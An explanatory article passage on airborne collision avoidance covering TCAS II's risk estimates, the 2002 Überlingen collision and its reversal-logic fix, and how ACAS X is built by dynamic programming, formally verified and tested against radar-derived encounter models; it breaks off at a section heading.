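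Katz and colleagues report an estimate from modelling and simulation that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 12.5%) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (1.6%) if both have it and both crews respond. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS II would cause some near mid-air collisions, but that the total with the system would be less than a tenth of the total without it.

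All these estimates depend on the other aircraft reporting its altitude accurately and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory, and on the pilot responding as the logic expects. False surveillance data would also make them unreliable, because every projection starts from the reported positions.

### Why nuisance alerts grew and the rules resisted change

Many unnecessary advisories occur when a climbing aircraft is about to level off, because a straight-line projection assumes the climb will continue. Suppose an airliner above 20,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below a converging aircraft. When the gap is 1,500 feet, the projected time to the same altitude is 30 seconds, which is below the 35-second threshold. If the crew had slowed the climb to 1,000 feet a minute, the time would be 90 seconds at that point and would never fall below 60.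 The FAA advises pilots to slow the climb over the last 1,000 feet, but many operators are reluctant to interfere with autopilots that climb faster to save fuel.

Growing traffic produced more encounters of this kind. The designers had planned for up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, the highest density they foresaw over the following 20 years. Nuisance alerts are worst in busy areas around airports, where some pilots keep their distance by eye and may properly fly closer together than the thresholds allow for. Katz and colleagues attribute the problem to assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s but are now outdated.

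Engineers could not simply lower the thresholds, because this would also have delayed the advisories that prevent collisions. Adding exceptions was difficult too, because the logic already contained many special cases, and a change to one rule could affect the collision risk and the alert rate in encounters unrelated to the original problem. Even small changes needed extensive analysis before regulators would approve them. Version 7.0 of the standard was approved in December 1997 and the next version, 7.1, in June 2008.

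A correction that might have prevented the Überlingen collision was caught up in this process. Engineers had already developed it when the accident happened.

### The night of 1 July 2002

The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the collision from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of one of the TCAS computers (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were over southern Germany, in airspace managed by the Swiss control centre in Zurich. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

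Technicians at Zurich were changing how the centre divided its upper airspace. From 21:13 the controllers' screens ran in a fallback mode, which had no on-screen short-term conflict alert and no longer matched radar targets to flight plans automatically. Zurich's manual required 7 nautical miles between aircraft in this mode instead of 5. After 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of use, and the backup telephone system developed a fault.

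One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other had to cover two workstations on different radio frequencies and had not been told that extra technical staff were there to help.

At 21:29:50 the Boeing reached 36,000 feet. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew, flying at the same altitude, called Zurich. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on courses that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller tried seven times to telephone the airport about it.

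At 21:33:24 a conflict alert went off at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the two aircraft were to keep 1,000 feet of vertical separation, but he gave the instruction a minute after that.

Both TCAS computers issued a traffic advisory at 21:34:42, when the aircraft were 9.9 nautical miles apart. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, in a message that lasted almost eight seconds. At 21:34:56, as the message ended and the pilot pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a "climb" advisory. At the same moment, the Boeing's TCAS issued a "descend" advisory, because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower.

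The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:03 the controller, who had received no reply, repeated the instruction, and the discussion stopped. The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually at ten o'clock, on the left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

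The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and went back to handling the Airbus. An audible conflict alert had sounded at Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. At 21:35:10 the Boeing's advisory strengthened to "increase descent". At 21:35:19 its crew reported a TCAS descent by radio, and the controller did not hear that either. The Tupolev's advisory strengthened to "increase climb" at 21:35:24, and again only the copilot remarked on it. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

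The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories, so the straight-line estimate of the time remaining was almost exact. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigators confirmed that the TCAS II logic issued the advisories as designed, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

The Tupolev's crew had been given contradictory guidance about whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual described visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. None of the crew had practised responding to an advisory in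 a simulator, and the operator said that its pilots had never received one in flight.

The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. It also named systemic causes, including the contradictory rules on TCAS and the night staffing at Zurich.

### Why the advisories never reversed

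Version 7.0 could reverse both advisories if the situation changed. Had the Boeing's crew been told to climb once the Tupolev was committed to its descent, the aircraft might have separated. The BFU lists four conditions for a reversal:

- The projected separation had to be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude already, in the new direction.
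- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the projected collision.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. But the second condition is not met when one crew follows its advisory and the other moves the same way, because the two aircraft can then stay at nearly the same altitude as they descend. At Überlingen, the conditions for a reversal were never met. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart vertically.

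A near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001 had been a warning. The captain of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had advised a climb, and the other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending.

A change to TCAS's reversal logic, CP 112, already existed when the Überlingen accident happened. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with this change and found that TCAS would have reversed the advisories, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test TCAS, describes a version called CP112E, proposed in 2004 in response to European findings about the same weakness. The new reversal logic became part of the version 7.1 standard in 2008, six years after the accident.

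Version 7.1 detects what the FAA calls a vertical chase with a low vertical miss distance, and can reverse the advisories even when the aircraft are close in altitude. It also does this when the other aircraft has no TCAS and manoeuvres the wrong way.

The other main change in version 7.1 was to replace the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The correct response to the old advisory was always to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The new instruction is sometimes stronger than the encounter requires, and the FAA expected it to cause slightly larger departures from assigned altitudes. The designers accepted this because pilots were less likely to misunderstand the new wording. *TCAS II version 7.1*, a summary of the changes, states that the new version is mandatory in European airspace. Older versions may still be used in American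 airspace.

A reversal is still a last resort. It comes late, and a crew that has followed its advisories so far must change direction within two and a half seconds. The logic allows only one such reversal in an encounter between two equipped aircraft.

### Advisories before controllers

It would have been safer at Überlingen for both crews to follow their advisories, whatever the controller said. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

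Putting the TCAS advisory ahead of the controller's instruction makes sense because TCAS coordinates its instructions with the other aircraft and updates its data about once a second. The controller's radar picture at Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other traffic was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already left that altitude, but the screen did not yet show a clear descent.

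The FAA's guidance still lets a crew disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Überlingen shows how risky the second exception can be. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but the BFU concluded that nobody could reliably judge another aircraft's altitude or path by eye on a dark night at that height.

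The rule also depends on the controller knowing about the advisory, so the crew usually has to report it. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their first advisory, partly because the radio channel was busy. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, but ICAO has no provisions on how controllers should use them.

The rule has not ended such conflicts. In 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and a Raytheon business jet received opposite advisories near Fribourg in Switzerland, and both crews began to follow them. Nine seconds later a controller told the Raytheon's crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft passed about 100 feet apart in altitude.

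### How well pilots match the model

The estimated benefit of TCAS II depends on how pilots respond to it. The simulations support the argument that its logic was accurate for pilots who obeyed it, and that the people at Überlingen did not behave as the model assumed. A figure such as 62 therefore measures how well the system works when crews respond, and a regulator also needs to know how often they do.

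EUROCONTROL reported in 2017 that pilots followed advisories inaccurately in about 25% of cases. This covers a range of errors, many of them much less serious than the Tupolev's, and it does not mean that a quarter of crews ignored their advisories. Even so, a rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit falls when crews do ignore them. Suppose that one crew fails to respond in a quarter of encounters between equipped aircraft, and that the protection in those encounters is the same as if only one aircraft had TCAS. The remaining risk is then:

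0.75 × (1 ÷ 62) + 0.25 × (1 ÷ 8) ≈ 4.3%

The risk falls by a factor of about 23 instead of 62. A crew that manoeuvres in the wrong direction does more harm than one that does nothing, so the true benefit could be lower still.

Training and procedures have improved how pilots respond to resolution advisories. The FAA reported in 2011 that wrong-way responses had become rare, and that most failures to respond occurred when pilots could see the other aircraft or were making parallel approaches in good weather. But pilots get little practice in flight, because short- and medium-haul aircraft receive only about one advisory per 1,000 flight hours, and long-haul aircraft about one per 3,000. A short-haul pilot who flies 800 hours a year can expect one roughly every 15 months, so the FAA wants operators to rehearse a variety of advisories in simulators.

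Engineers can also make the aircraft behave more as the model assumes. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the avoiding manoeuvre, so the result no longer depends on how quickly the pilot reacts. Alternatively, engineers can make the model more like the pilots. The designers of ACAS X replaced the fixed five-second delay with a range of possible delays, each with a probability, and used this model to compute a table of advice in advance.

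## ACAS X: computing the best advisory in advance

TCAS II works out its advice during an encounter, using rules that engineers wrote and then corrected over decades. For ACAS X, a computer does most of the calculation during development. Engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and assign a penalty to each bad outcome. An optimisation program then calculates the expected penalty for every advisory in millions of possible situations. The aircraft carries the resulting logic table and, once a second, looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

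Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed this approach for the FAA. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos argued that people find it easier to model aircraft and specify good performance than to write rules that work in every encounter, and that computers are better at allowing for the unlikely events that can end in a collision.

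### The encounter as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, costs, and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that helps predict the next second.

ACAS Xa, the airliner version, describes an encounter with five variables:

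- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship
- the ownship's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, again called tau
- the advisory already on display.

Unlike in TCAS II, tau here is the time until the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the NMAC limit.

The actions are the advisories, plus the option of issuing none. The 2011 prototype's first advisory could only be to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The prototype could later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet a minute, reverse it or withdraw it. By 2015 ACAS Xa had 16 advisories, including gentler ones such as "do not climb".

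The transition probabilities describe what the aircraft may do next. In the first prototype, an aircraft that is not following an advisory gets a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. If it starts in level flight, the standard deviation of its altitude is about 155 feet after 20 seconds and 440 feet after 40.

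The pilot's response is uncertain too. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modeled it with probabilities instead of a fixed delay. Each second, a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of doing so, which makes the average delay five seconds. About 40% of these simulated pilots have still not responded after five seconds, and 11% after twelve. For a strengthened or reversed advisory, the chance rises to one in four each second.

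The details of the pilot model affect the advice. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared two pilot models with the same costs. In the first, pilots ignore all advisories until they respond to a changed one. In the second, they may keep following the old advisory until then. In the plotted example, where both aircraft were level and the pilot was already responding to a "descend" advisory, the first model never led to a stronger descent, but the second sometimes did. The second also led to reversed advisories in a wider range of states, to leave time for a pilot who was still descending.

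Finally, the designers assigned a cost of 1 to an NMAC, 0.01 to an alert, 0.01 to a reversal and 0.009 to a strengthened advisory. They also gave a tiny reward for each second without an advisory, so that the system would withdraw advisories once the danger had passed. Because an NMAC has a cost of 1, its expected cost equals its probability. Ignoring the other costs and the reward, an alert therefore lowers the expected total cost if it cuts the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

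### The Bellman equation and a toy table

Once the model is complete, the cost of an advisory has two parts: its immediate cost, and the average cost of whatever comes next, assuming the system makes the best choice at every later step. The Bellman equation expresses this as:

J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s, a, s′) × J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′)

J<sub>k</sub>(s) = the smallest J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) over all advisories a

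Here s is the present state, a is an advisory, and k is the number of steps left. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability of moving to state s′. At time zero, the cost is 1 for an NMAC and 0 for anything else. Backward dynamic programming uses these values to calculate the costs one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. This accounts for every possible path without listing them. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that there are more possible paths than particles in the universe, but that the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

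A toy version with a single variable shows how this works. Suppose the ownship's height above the intruder is always an integer. If the height is 0 when time runs out, the aircraft collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Each time step with an alert adds a penalty of 0.01. Without an alert, the height changes by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With an alert, it changes by 1 in the advised direction with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays the same.

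One step before the end, at altitude 0, the chance of a collision is 0.50 without an alert. With an alert it is 0.25, so the total cost is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and alerting is better. At altitude 1, the chance of a collision without an alert is 0.25. A "climb" alert reduces it to zero because the aircraft either rises or stays where it is, so the total cost is 0.01.

Two steps before the end, the computer uses those results:

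- At altitude 0, an alert costs 0.01 + 3/4 × 0.01 + 1/4 × 0.26 = 0.0825, against 0.135 without one.
- At altitude 1, a "climb" alert costs 0.01 + 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0.01 = 0.0125, against 0.07 without one.

Two further steps give this table, in which the values below altitude 0 mirror those above it:

| Relative altitude | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
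| 2 | 0 (no alert) | 0.0025 (no alert) | 0.0044 (no alert) | 0.0061 (no alert) |
| 1 | 0.01 (climb) | 0.0125 (climb) | 0.015 (climb) | 0.0170 (climb) |
| 0 | 0.26 (climb or descend) | 0.0825 (climb or descend) | 0.04 (climb or descend) | 0.0275 (no alert) |

With four steps left, the best choice is to alert at altitude 1 but to wait at altitude 0, where the aircraft are on a collision course. The aircraft may well drift apart without help, and a step later it will be clearer which way to send the ownship. The full-size tables show the same pattern. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, ACAS X delays its alert until it is clearer which will end up above the other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the TCAS rules contain no such delay.

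The toy table is an exact solution to its model, but the model could be wrong. Suppose pilots respond to only half the alerts instead of three-quarters. One step out, at altitude 0, the chance of a collision with an alert is 50% instead of the assumed 25%, the same as without an alert. Two steps out, a crew that gets the table's advice has a 25% chance of colliding, compared with 6.25% under the model's assumptions and 37.5% without alerts. The risk ratio is therefore 67% instead of 17%.

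Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested how much errors of this kind matter in a larger model. They optimised a table for random accelerations of 8 feet per second squared, then simulated aircraft with values from 0 to 15. The table issued the fewest alerts when the assumption was right, and performance worsened gradually as the value rose above 8. They also tried a more cautious calculation that used several models and assigned each advisory its highest cost under any of them. In simulated encounters based on radar data, this cut the probability of an NMAC from 0.088% to 0.030%, while the share of encounters with an alert rose from 93% to 96%.

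### From a grid of points to advice in flight

The designers calculate costs only at the points of a grid. The 2011 prototype's grid had 21 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 41 values of tau and 23 advisory states, for a total of 8.7 million points. The table took up 263 megabytes, and a single processor computed it in under a minute.

Between grid points, the computer takes a weighted average of the stored costs, a method called multilinear interpolation. It averages costs because there is no sensible midpoint between advisories such as "climb" and "descend". The averaging introduces solution error. The prototype's altitude points were 100 feet apart, so the only one inside the NMAC limit was at zero. If two aircraft finish 50 feet apart vertically, they have had an NMAC, with a true cost of 1, but interpolating between 1 at zero and 0 at 100 feet gives 0.5. By 2015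 the points were 50 feet apart at relative altitudes of up to 400 feet and further apart beyond that.

To allow for uncertainty about the present state, ACAS X uses a method called QMDP, which averages the table's costs over the possible states supplied by the tracking software and chooses the cheapest advisory:

best advisory = the a that minimises Σ<sub>s</sub> b(s) × J(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability that the true state is s. Suppose that, in the toy example with one step left, the tracker gives a 70% chance that the relative altitude is 2 and a 30% chance that it is 1. A system that used only the likeliest altitude would not alert, because the cost at altitude 2 is zero. QMDP gives an expected cost of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 without an alert and 0.01 with a "climb" alert, so it issues the alert.

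QMDP is itself an approximation, because it chooses actions as if all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that it works well on many problems but tends to fail when some actions would greatly reduce the uncertainty. For example, QMDP would have no reason to choose a small manoeuvre just to get a better view of the intruder.

The computer also estimates whether the pilot is responding. If it has advised a climb and the aircraft's vertical speed has not changed, it lowers its estimate of the probability that the pilot is complying, which may change the best advisory. At Überlingen, TCAS II would have needed a special rule to recognise that the Tupolev was descending against its advisory. In ACAS X, the same calculation that chooses the first advisory can produce a reversal. The designers warn, though, that the estimate can become unstable if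 pilots behave in ways the model doesn't account for.

Some requirements don't fit into the table, so ACAS X adds penalties during flight. For example, it penalises "descend" advisories close to the ground and advisories that conflict with a coordination message from the other aircraft. These messages work as in TCAS II, so aircraft with either system can coordinate.

### Horizontal motion and several intruders

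The designers compressed all horizontal motion into tau to keep the table small. A single table with both vertical and horizontal variables would have taken more than a terabyte, so they solved two smaller problems, which took about 500 megabytes. One table gives the penalty for each advisory at each value of tau. The other gives the probability of each value of tau from the intruder's distance, relative speed and direction. In flight, the computer multiplies each penalty by the probability of its value of tau and adds up the results for each advisory.

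In one simulated encounter, the straight-line estimate of tau was about 22 seconds. The probability table gave a 40% chance that the aircraft would not come within 500 feet of each other horizontally in the next 40 seconds. If they did, the average time until they came that close was 12 seconds. The system therefore had to account for both a possible conflict sooner than the straight-line estimate and a good chance of no conflict.

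Splitting the problem in two assumes that an advisory does not change the aircraft's horizontal path and that the encounter is over as soon as the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The second assumption is reasonable for aircraft flying head-on, which stay that close for only a moment, but two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks may stay that close for much longer. The designers corrected for this by adding five steps to the calculation at tau = 0.

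ACAS X deals with several intruders in pairs. It looks up the cost of each advisory against each intruder separately, takes the worst cost for each advisory, and chooses the advisory whose worst cost is lowest. Suppose the costs are as follows:

| Advisory | Against intruder A | Against intruder B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

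With intruders A and B both present, ACAS X would issue no advisory, although it would advise a descent against A alone and a climb against B alone. Each cost is computed for one intruder, as if later advisories will be the best ones for avoiding that intruder alone, so the method can't plan a sequence such as descending below A and then climbing to avoid B. A table that covered both intruders together would be far too large.

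### Who sets the costs

The costs are judgements about how much disruption is acceptable. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they chose their first values somewhat arbitrarily. An alert cost of 0.01 makes up to about 100 alerts acceptable to prevent one near mid-air collision (NMAC). They compared tables computed with alert costs of 0.01 and 0.1, each optimal for its own costs. In one set of simulated encounters, using the more cautious method, the higher alert cost reduced the share with an alert from 96% to 83% but raised the probability of an NMAC from 0.03% to 0.29%.

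People therefore have to tune the costs by looking at the advisories they produce. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds of tuning. In each round, a team ran a version of the logic through recorded traffic and simulated encounters, compared the results with TCAS II and the design goals, and decided what to change next. Experts also reviewed individual encounters, especially those with reversals. Katz and colleagues report that one cycle of tuning took 15 months, with some changes made by hand and others by an automated search. The search used a statistical approximation of the full simulation, because rerunning every encounter after each change took a lot of computation.

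The 2012 results favoured ACAS X overall, but even after tuning it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS II during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The designers had left these approaches out of the model, so its random accelerations did not describe two aircraft that both intend to fly straight to neighbouring runways. They thought a solution might need extra information from the other aircraft.

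### One method, several versions

Engineers can adapt ACAS X to another type of aircraft by changing the states, actions and costs and rerunning the optimisation. ACAS Xa uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS II, which reduces the need to retrain airline pilots. ACAS Xu and sXu, the versions for larger and smaller drones, also advise turns, because many drones can't climb or descend quickly. Their table for turns has seven variables: distance, bearing, relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost.

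Turns also make coordination harder. If one aircraft climbs, the other should descend, whatever the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example both to the right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. The best combination for crossing paths is less obvious. ACAS Xu has a separate table, computed in a similar way, for choosing the coordination message.

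ACAS Xr is for helicopters and air taxis. Air taxis may have to stay within narrow corridors, so their developers suggested changing speed instead of leaving the route. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) built a table for this in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*. It needed 94 values for the ownship's speed alone so that a slight acceleration would register on the grid, and they had to lengthen each time step from one second to ten to keep the calculation manageable. In one standard set of simulated encounters, speed advisories alone gave a risk ratio 6 to 69 times as high as the other kinds of advisory. Slowing down in front of a head-on intruder only delays the collision, and a finer grid would not help because no available speed change can resolve the encounter.

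### Checking the table by proof

The optimisation minimises average cost, so it does not guarantee that any particular table entry is safe. Formal verification can provide that guarantee, within its assumptions. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) describes an early attempt to apply it to ACAS X, with tasks agreed with the development team. FAA-funded researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory carried out the most extensive check.

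Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, began by working out a safe region for each advisory. This is the set of intruder positions from which there can be no NMAC if the pilot follows the advisory. For "climb at 1,500 feet a minute", they traced the slowest climb that complies. A pilot may climb faster, so an intruder above that path is never safe, but one far enough below or to the side of it is. They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no NMAC can occur if every advisory respects its safe region. Their proof makes these assumptions:

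- The system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft.
- There is one intruder, with no collision avoidance system, which flies in a straight line at constant horizontal and vertical speed.
- The ownship does not turn.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, accelerates at a quarter of g or more (a third for strengthened advisories), and keeps following the advisory until a new one arrives. Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of g.

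The researchers then compared these regions with the advice in run 13, a 2015 version of the table. They checked every grid point, about 649 billion, by combining 698,819 horizontal situations with 928,125 combinations of vertical motion and advisory state. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice fell outside the safe region although a different advisory would have been inside one. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points) when pilots responded after three seconds, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) when pilots responded immediately.

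The other 97.7% includes points at which no advisory could be proved safe, so not all of those points were safe. The percentages also count every grid point equally, although some situations are much rarer in real traffic than others. Many counterexamples would not end in an NMAC, because the proof assumes the crew will follow an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X reconsiders its advisory every second and would often have issued a better one in time.

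One counterexample did show a fault. The ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second. Without an advisory, the ownship would have climbed through the intruder's altitude after 12 seconds and passed about 1,000 feet above it ten seconds later. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot obeyed at once, the ownship would level off within about six seconds, and the intruder would descend to within 67 feet of its altitude as they passed.

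Other cases were marginal. In one, an intruder was 1,000 feet above the ownship, only 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet a minute. The table issued no alert. If the ownship then climbed for a second before getting a "descend" advisory, the aircraft would be 99.84 feet apart vertically about half a minute later, roughly two inches inside the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC.

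The check covered only the grid points, and interpolating between them can produce advice that appears at none of the surrounding points. Suppose that at one point "climb" has a cost of 0.01, "level off" 0.03 and "descend" 0.09, and that at the next point the costs of "climb" and "descend" are swapped. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both have a cost of 0.05, so "level off" has the lowest cost, though it did at neither point. Jeannin and colleagues were working on a way to prove whole cells of the grid safe. Their check also left out the extra costs that ACAS X adds in flight for the ground and for coordination.

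### How the designers responded

The "do not climb" example led to a change in ACAS X. An inspection of the table found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, the part of the problem that the designers had compressed into tau. They began to improve the estimate, and Jeannin and colleagues reported that their discussions of other counterexamples had also improved the design. The two groups were considering three ways to use the safe regions directly:

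- adding a very high cost for unsafe advice to the optimisation
- checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it was outside the safe region
- adding the safe regions to the costs that ACAS X already applies in flight.

Some counterexamples need no correction, because the designers accept a small chance of an NMAC at some points to avoid alerting in many encounters that would end safely. A proof that requires safety in every possible case will flag all such choices, including the deliberate delay when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) brought the proof closer to how ACAS X works by also accepting an advisory if a later one could still correct it. This made the test fairer for preventive advisories such as "do not climb", and it still uncovered unexpected behaviour.

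The assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line was harder to remove. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions. The intruder may change its vertical speed and, in some models, its horizontal motion in the most harmful way possible. The paper identifies conditions under which the ownship always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The proof needs a limit on how hard the intruder can manoeuvre, since an ownship can't reliably escape from a more agile aircraft.

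The new result covers more intruders, but it guarantees only that a safe response exists in the game, and the pilot has to choose it, whereas in the 2015 proof every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC. The proofs concern the safe regions, so applying them to ACAS X would still mean comparing those regions with a table of at least half a trillion cases.

The software kept changing during testing. A nine-month trial on flights across the United States showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software needed adjusting. ACAS Xa has since become an international standard, which gives manufacturers the logic as computer code. They can update an aircraft's advice by loading a new table, but each new table has to be checked again. The safe regions are formulas, so researchers can reuse them with different delays, accelerations or tables. Better tools are also reducing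 the work behind the proofs. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, while the method in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives an explicit safe region automatically from the aircraft's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses another step that researchers had done by hand, transferring the proof from a formula that is easy to reason about to one that a computer can check quickly.

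## How the collision risk of ACAS X was estimated

A formal proof can show that an advisory is safe under stated assumptions, but regulators also want to know how often aircraft carrying ACAS X would still nearly collide in ordinary traffic, with real pilots and imperfect tracking. Near mid-air collisions are too rare to measure their frequency from flights alone, so engineers generate millions of encounters and simulate each one with and without the system. The estimated risk depends heavily on the encounter model, the statistical model that produces those encounters.

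### Building encounters from radar tracks

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) that dangerous encounters are too rare for engineers to rely on replaying radar recordings, so they have to generalise from the few they have recorded. MITRE's first encounter model, in 1984, used data from 12 radar sites and covered only vertical motion. A European model completed in 2006 added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then built a model in which an aircraft can change its turn and climb rates every second, and its engineers later used this model to assess ACAS X.

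*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* describes how Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) built their encounter model. They collected about 24 million flight hours of data from more than 120 US radars between December 2007 and August 2008. Their software joined the radar reports into tracks and used a loose version of the TCAS alerting rules to find pairs of aircraft close enough for a collision avoidance system to act. It found 411,867 encounters, excluding those below 1,000 feet above the ground, formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and flights in special use airspace.

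Some of the recorded crews had probably already responded to TCAS. The researchers could not remove this effect, because the data did not show which aircraft carried the system. They expected it to cause little bias, since American pilots responded to TCAS at a fairly low rate and often avoided other aircraft by eye anyway.

Sixteen variables describe each encounter, and two Bayesian networks generate their values. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables pointing to it. The first network sets up the encounter. It starts with the altitude layer and then draws the class of airspace. Of the 197,960 recorded encounters between 1,000 and 3,000 feet, 22,504 were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, so the probability of Class B in that layer is:

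(22,504 + 1) ÷ (197,960 + 4) ≈ 11.4%

Adding one to the count for each of the four classes keeps any class from having a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the data. The network then draws the aircraft's types, speeds, climb rates and turn rates, the angle at which they meet, and the distance between them at their closest point. Because each draw depends on earlier ones, the model rarely produces an aircraft that turns fast while climbing fast.

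The second network generates the motion by drawing new climb and turn rates each second, which depend on the current rates and the altitude layer. An encounter normally lasts 50 seconds, 40 of them before the closest point. The program simulates each aircraft's path separately, then shifts and rotates the two paths so that the aircraft pass at the distance drawn earlier.

The researchers had to decide which variables to connect with arrows. Too few arrows would lose real correlations, and too many would require more data than they had. They scored candidate networks by how well each fit the radar data, with a penalty for complexity. In a related model for aircraft that controllers are not handling, a network with no arrows had 16 parameters and one with every possible arrow had 7,651,840. The highest-scoring network had 9,296.

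That related model is uncorrelated, meaning that it draws the two flight paths independently and then combines them. It suits encounters in which pilots flying visually come close by chance, or in which the intruder has no transponder. The correlated model is for encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and a controller is handling at least one of them. The controller may already have turned one aircraft because of the other, so this model draws both paths together.

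To validate the correlated model, the researchers compared recorded and generated encounters on features they had not built into it. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Slow-closing encounters, which are hard for TCAS, made up 0.34% of the recorded set and 0.56% of the generated one, so the simulated test is slightly harder than real traffic.

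### Simulating rare events

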